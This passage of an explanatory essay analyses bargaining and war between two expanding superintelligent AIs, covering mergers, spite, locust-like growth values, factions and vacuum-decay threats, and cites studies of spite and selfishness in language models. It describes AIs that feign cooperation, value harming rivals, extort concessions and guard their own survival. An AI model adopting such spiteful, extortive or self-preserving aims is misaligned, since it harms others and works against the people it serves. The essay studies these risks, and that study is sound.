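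A's machines at the border could agree to a merger on its behalf only if A had authorized them to do so before they left home, and if its distant colonies would accept the result. Otherwise, B might hand over its territory and later find that most of A had refused to join. Even after a completed merger, the successor would be many separate machines running the same program, each with old information about the others, and would look much like two swarms that had adopted the same policy. One participant in the discussion asked what two cooperating systems gain by calling themselves one.

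### Whether real systems could merge

In a 2019 online debate, supporters of the idea argued that AIs could coordinate far more easily than people, partly because people cannot average their goals and build a successor that pursues the result. Other participants suggested raising children and arranged marriages between noble families as human equivalents. A supporter replied that parents usually hand over their property as late as possible, whereas merging AIs would do so as soon as they could.

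A sceptic objected that an advanced AI's goals may be encoded in a neural network and hard to write down as a utility function. The reply was that the AIs could instead isolate the parts of their networks that evaluate outcomes, and build a successor that maximised a weighted average of those parts' outputs. They would still have to look inside the networks to agree on the weights, because one network might output larger numbers than the other even if its AI cared no more about the outcomes.

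This reply assumes that an AI's goals can be separated from the rest of it. Supporters argued that AIs with separable goals would merge, gain the benefits of cooperation and outcompete AIs without them. That argument is weak for A and B, because each may have developed without any rival nearby. A better reason to expect separable goals is that an AI that improves itself would want a stable, explicit record of its values to protect them from drift and manipulation. A and B have had hundreds of millions of years to make one. Even without such a record, they could negotiate a successor whose values were a rough compromise, though each would find it harder to check that the successor matched the agreement.

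Coordination could also be harder for AIs than for people. People find it hard to hide from punishment because they have bodies, but a program that can copy itself anywhere may easily break an agreement and escape. AIs may differ more from one another than people do, which would make them harder to predict, and they may lack the human inclination to trust.

Supporters answered that designers can search a much wider range of minds than evolution produced, and that some should be very good at coordination. They argued that designers or competition would favour these minds because cooperation brings an advantage. A critic replied that evolution often rewards organisms that take the benefits of cooperation without contributing, so the advantage may go to minds that are good at appearing cooperative.

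Simple goals should make merging easier. A paperclip maximiser that cares only about the number of paperclips would not object to being replaced by a successor that will make more of them, whereas a person may also care about being the one who achieves something, or about surviving to enjoy it.

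## Goals and factions that make peace harder

If A is a paperclip maximiser, it is easy to bargain with because it cares only about paperclips. It will leave B alone whenever that yields more of them than fighting would. Bargaining becomes harder if A also cares what happens to B or what B does with its territory, and harder still if A's machines have different goals.

### Caring about the other side's losses

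Suppose A would give up s units of its own to make B lose one. It then prefers a peaceful share of x units to war when

x − s × (100 − x) > 45 − s × 25

Here 45 and 25 are the war payoffs from the running example. If s is 0.5, A insists on at least 55 units instead of 45. The same attitude in B lowers the most that B will concede:

| Units a spiteful side gives up to make the other lose one | A's possible share if only A is spiteful | A's possible share if both are |
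|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 to 75 | 45 to 75 |
| 0.25 | 51 to 75 | 51 to 69 |
| 0.5 | 55 to 75 | 55 to 65 |
| 1 | 60 to 75 | no deal |
| 3 | 67.5 to 75 | no deal |

If only A is spiteful, some deal always remains. B will settle for slightly more than the 25 units it expects from war, and A can keep the 30 units that war would have destroyed. If both are spiteful, there is no deal that both prefer to war when the product of their s values is 1 or more.

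Narrowing the bargaining range raises the risk of war even if the range stays open. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that conflict-prone preferences make hidden information, weak commitments and miscoordination more likely to end in war. In the earlier example of hidden strength, B gambled on a low offer when it thought A was more than 50 per cent likely to be weak. If A has an s of 0.5, the safe offer rises from 75 units to 85, and B gambles when it thinks the chance that A is weak is above 40 per cent.

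A might instead find B's existence intolerable. Suppose B's survival is as bad for A as losing E units, and a war has probability w of eliminating B. A then needs at least 45 + wE units to keep the peace. B won't concede more than 75, so no deal exists once wE reaches 30. If A would eliminate B by winning the war, w is A's chance of winning, 0.6, and an E of 50 is enough to rule out a deal. But if B has 100,000 galaxies, it would survive losing one region. If w is one in a million, E must reach 30 million before A would fight over this region for that reason.

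### Which objections B could buy off

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, defines spite as a desire to frustrate others' preferences for its own sake, at least under some conditions. The desire may be directed at everyone, a particular group, or only those the agent thinks have wronged it.

A side with general spite is hard to appease because it rejects some deals that would help both sides. In the earlier exchange of iron for hydrogen, A's result rose from 60 units to 80 and B's from 40 to 80. If A's s were 1, it would refuse, because its lead over B would shrink from 20 units to zero. B can still offer A more territory, but only up to the point where B would rather fight.

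A vengeful A may have nothing against B when they first meet, but it becomes dangerous if it later sees an apparent treaty violation in light that is millions of years old. An A that punishes only to deter would stop once punishment no longer served that purpose, whereas a vengeful A would value the harm itself. If A's wish to punish has a limit, B could perhaps settle the matter by accepting a fixed penalty. The Center on Long-Term Risk also describes agents with no such limit, which would rather punish forever than accept any settlement except the one they prefer. Two such agents with different preferences would behave as though they had made incompatible commitments, although neither had chosen to.

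A moral objection can be much easier to deal with than spite. Suppose B's factories run on minds that suffer, and each unit of B's production is as bad for A as losing half a unit of its own. If B keeps those factories, the range is 55 to 75, just as it is when A's s is 0.5. But if B can switch to painless factories by giving up a tenth of its output, A will accept as little as 32.5 units in return, and B will concede up to 72. That range is wider than it was when both sides cared only about themselves. (B also has a reason to extort A by building cruel factories and demanding concessions to close them.) If A objects to staples themselves, however they are made, B has no small concession that would satisfy A, and the objection works exactly like spite.

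### How training could produce such goals

The Center on Long-Term Risk considers it quite unlikely that an AI would see no downside at all to conflict, and worries more about milder versions of that attitude. Macé and colleagues focus on spite partly because preferences tend to last, since agents generally work to preserve them. If A became spiteful in its first years, it could therefore still be spiteful when it meets B.

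They describe four ways in which training could select for spite. Spite can serve as a commitment device. If B makes a single offer to a weak A and knows that A's s is 0.5, it must offer 55 units instead of 45, so A gains by being spiteful. Spite can also help an agent directly. If training keeps whichever agent scores highest, an agent can win by lowering the others' scores as well as by raising its own. An AI might also learn spite by imitating people who retaliate even when they gain nothing from it. Finally, it might become spiteful by generalising badly from training in which spite played little part. For example, agents may learn to cooperate because each would punish betrayal for ever. Since nobody betrays, nobody carries out the punishment, and training never corrects its harshness.

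Researchers have tested language models for these dispositions. In *neuralFOMO*, Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) had eight models choose how to allocate points to themselves and a peer. In one version, a model could take 5 points and give the peer 7, or take 4 and give it 1. The remaining options left the peer with a negative score and the model with 2 points or −1. Some models gave up points to reduce the peer's advantage, while others maximised their own points. The prompts told each model whether it was ahead or behind, so a model that gave up points may have been trying to win rather than to do harm. In *Outraged AI* (2025), models played an observer who had 10 points and could spend up to 9 of them to wipe out the earnings of someone who had divided 30 points with another player. The paper found that the models gave more weight to emotion than to the points they would lose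 when enforcing fairness.

In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans trained a model to maximise its payoff against a cooperative opponent in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The model learned to betray its opponent, and then became more selfish in unrelated tests. The ordinary bargaining model already assumes selfishness, so this result doesn't narrow the range. Zero-sum games are a closer test of spite, because we can't tell from the score whether an agent wants to win or wants its opponent to lose. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* reports experiments on whether training on such games leads to spite elsewhere, but the group had not yet published the results.

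*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games and attributed the models' different strategic habits to how their developers trained them. Together these experiments make it plausible that training shapes how an AI treats rivals, but they provide little evidence about which attitudes would survive in a system that had redesigned itself many times.

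### Values that only grow and consume

Spite makes a neighbour harder to satisfy, and other values might make it harder to compete with. In his 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith discussed the "strategy-stealing assumption", the idea that a side's goals need not put it at a disadvantage because it can copy its rivals' successful strategies. If this holds, a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser would expand and fight in the same way and differ only in what they eventually make.

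Carlsmith's main counterexample is a "locust-like" system, whose only goal is to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. On reaching a galaxy, it might burn all of it to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. A paperclip maximiser could do the same, but it would lose the matter it could have turned into paperclips.

However, an extra 1 per cent of speed gains little. Suppose both fronts start together, 1,000 million light-years apart, and A's travels at 80 per cent of light speed. If B's is 1 per cent faster, they meet about 2.5 million light-years closer to A's home than they would at equal speeds, roughly the distance between neighbouring large galaxies. With no rival in the way, B would eventually reach about 3 per cent more space than it would at A's speed. Cosmic expansion would probably stop the race before the locusts could surround anyone.

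A patient system can also race as hard as a locust while there is unclaimed space ahead, and make paperclips only in regions the front has already passed. The extra instructions add almost nothing to a probe's mass. If they slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, it would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind over 10 billion light-years.

Carlsmith's deeper worry is that nobody can negotiate with locusts to stop the waste. Two sides with paperclip-like goals in an arms race would both gain by agreeing to build fewer weapons, but a locust likes building them. That rules out disarmament, but a border may still be possible, because a locust does better by accepting a peaceful division of territory if war would leave it with less to consume.

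Defence that takes few resources would limit the damage further. The commenter who put the chance of defence dominance at about 80 per cent expected locusts to destroy only about a fifth of the future's value on average. Carlsmith was less confident about the physics. He thought a civilisation that had restrained its own growth would lose to fully grown locusts from elsewhere, or get caught in an arms race with them. He also admitted that the example is "a little cheat-sy", since he could pick the rival values that would cause the most trouble.

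### Selection at the front

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, argued that something like locusts could come to dominate a front even if the first colonists had other aims. In his model, colonies grow at "oases", such as stars, and then launch "seeds" towards new ones. The first seed to land at an oasis keeps it. The average number of seeds from one colony that survive the journey is

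G = R / (C × M)

where R is the resources available for launching, C is the amount each seed requires, and M is the number of seeds a colony must launch for one to survive.

If G is above 1, the colonists at the front multiply. Some of them could get ahead of the rest by launching sooner or aiming further, though fewer of their seeds would survive. Their descendants then form the new front, where the same thing can happen again, until G falls to 1. By then, each colony at the leading edge puts all its resources into speed, and on average only one of its seeds founds another colony. Colonists that kept some resources for other purposes have fallen behind.

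The argument holds only if colonies' values differ or can change, the colonies are independent enough to act on those values, and selection has enough time to work. If a superintelligence copies its goal exactly, there is no variation to select from. Sandberg adds that long jumps leave few generations for selection to act on. In the worked example, jumps of 60 million light-years bring A's front to the first meeting point in only ten generations. Hanson (2008) later wrote that the mix of "personalities" among our descendants depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

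If selection operates within A, the machines that meet B first and have to negotiate with it will be the fastest ones, and possibly those least interested in paperclips.

### Whether each side stays united

A divided swarm could start the kind of war that Fearon set aside, in which those who choose to fight leave most of the harm to others. Suppose a peaceful border gives A 60 units, and a faction at the border receives a tenth of them. In a war, the faction would seize half of whatever A won and bear a third of A's losses:

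| | Border faction | Rest of A | A as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| War | 25 | 20 | 45 |

The faction attacks, although A as a whole would lose 15 units. The rest of A could give the faction 20 units to keep the peace and still have 34. But the faction would have to trust the rest of A to deliver, and other border posts would learn that threatening to start a war brings a reward.

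Distance makes it hard for A to prevent this. Olson calculates how many signals, n, a new colony and its home galaxy can send back and forth before the expansion of space separates them for good:

n = R_max / R − c / v

Here R is the distance between them, R_max is the furthest that light leaving today can ever travel, and v is the speed of the front. For the nearest large galaxy outside our Local Group, 6 million light-years away, n is about 2,770. For a supercluster 230 million light-years away, it is about 70. If A began expanding today, its home and the first meeting point, 600 million light-years apart, could exchange 26 signals, 13 in each direction, over the future of the universe.

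Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* that distance breaks up a single culture. A culture depends on coordination and sometimes on coercion, and neither works once messages take longer to arrive than the culture takes to change. They therefore expect a species that spans many stars to become a "supercivilization", a large set of separate cultures that share only their origin. An article in Nautilus argues from evolutionary biology and international relations theory that spreading through space could make humanity's annihilation more likely, even without aliens to fight. A published reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, calls this Hobbesian picture "largely flawed and unpersuasive".

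Both arguments for division concern living populations, whose values change. A digital system can compare redundant copies of its goal and repair any that differ. Each machine could also check its copy against a 256-bit code, which a random error has about a 1 in 10^77 chance of passing. If every star in 30 million galaxies had a hundred billion billion machines, each checking once a second for 30 billion years, and every check met a corrupted copy, the chance that any would pass is about one in 400 billion billion. Random errors are therefore unlikely to divide A.

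An enemy could still tamper with both the goal and the code that checks it. Machines that have learned different things could also interpret the same instruction differently, for instance when deciding whether a new object counts as a paperclip. Even perfect copying doesn't help if the goal refers to the system itself. Two machines that each want "my own survival" have identical instructions but opposed interests, unlike two that want paperclips to exist. Copies that share a goal can still work against each other. One border post might attack B without knowing that another has signed a truce.

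### Weapons that destroy everything

A rogue faction would be most dangerous if it could set off vacuum decay. The bubble of lower-energy space releases energy in proportion to its volume, but its wall takes energy to make. For a bubble of radius r, the total is

E = 4πr²σ − (4/3)πr³ε

where σ is the energy per unit area of the wall and ε is the energy released per unit volume. A small bubble shrinks and disappears. Once r exceeds 2σ/ε, growth releases more energy than the wall absorbs, and the bubble keeps expanding. The commenter who expects defence dominance thought it about 40 per cent likely that somebody in our universe could set one off, a higher estimate than the one in *Destroying the universe*.

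Whoever triggers vacuum decay loses everything too, so A could doubt a threat from B to trigger it outright. B could instead threaten to run a one-in-a-million risk of triggering it unless A gives way. If each side's territory is worth 10 million units, each would lose 10 units on average from that risk. If B's territory is worth only 1 million units, B's average loss falls to 1 unit while A's stays at 10. The threat is therefore more useful to the side with less to lose, such as a faction that holds a single star.

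For some goals, carrying out the threat wouldn't be a loss. An A with an s of 0.5 and 1 million units of territory, beside a B with 10 million, values the situation at 1 − 5 = −4 million, so it would rather destroy both. An A that objected morally to B's production would also prefer this if B refused to change its methods. An impatient side might even gain by triggering decay inside its own region, because the surrounding matter would then last only a short time and patient rivals would have less reason to fight over it.

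Each side would also have to guard against its own machines. If A held 100,000 galaxies, and each had a one-in-a-million chance per million years of producing a faction willing to use the weapon, A could expect one such faction about every 10 million years. A could try to keep the method from its colonies, but technologically mature machines could probably rediscover it.
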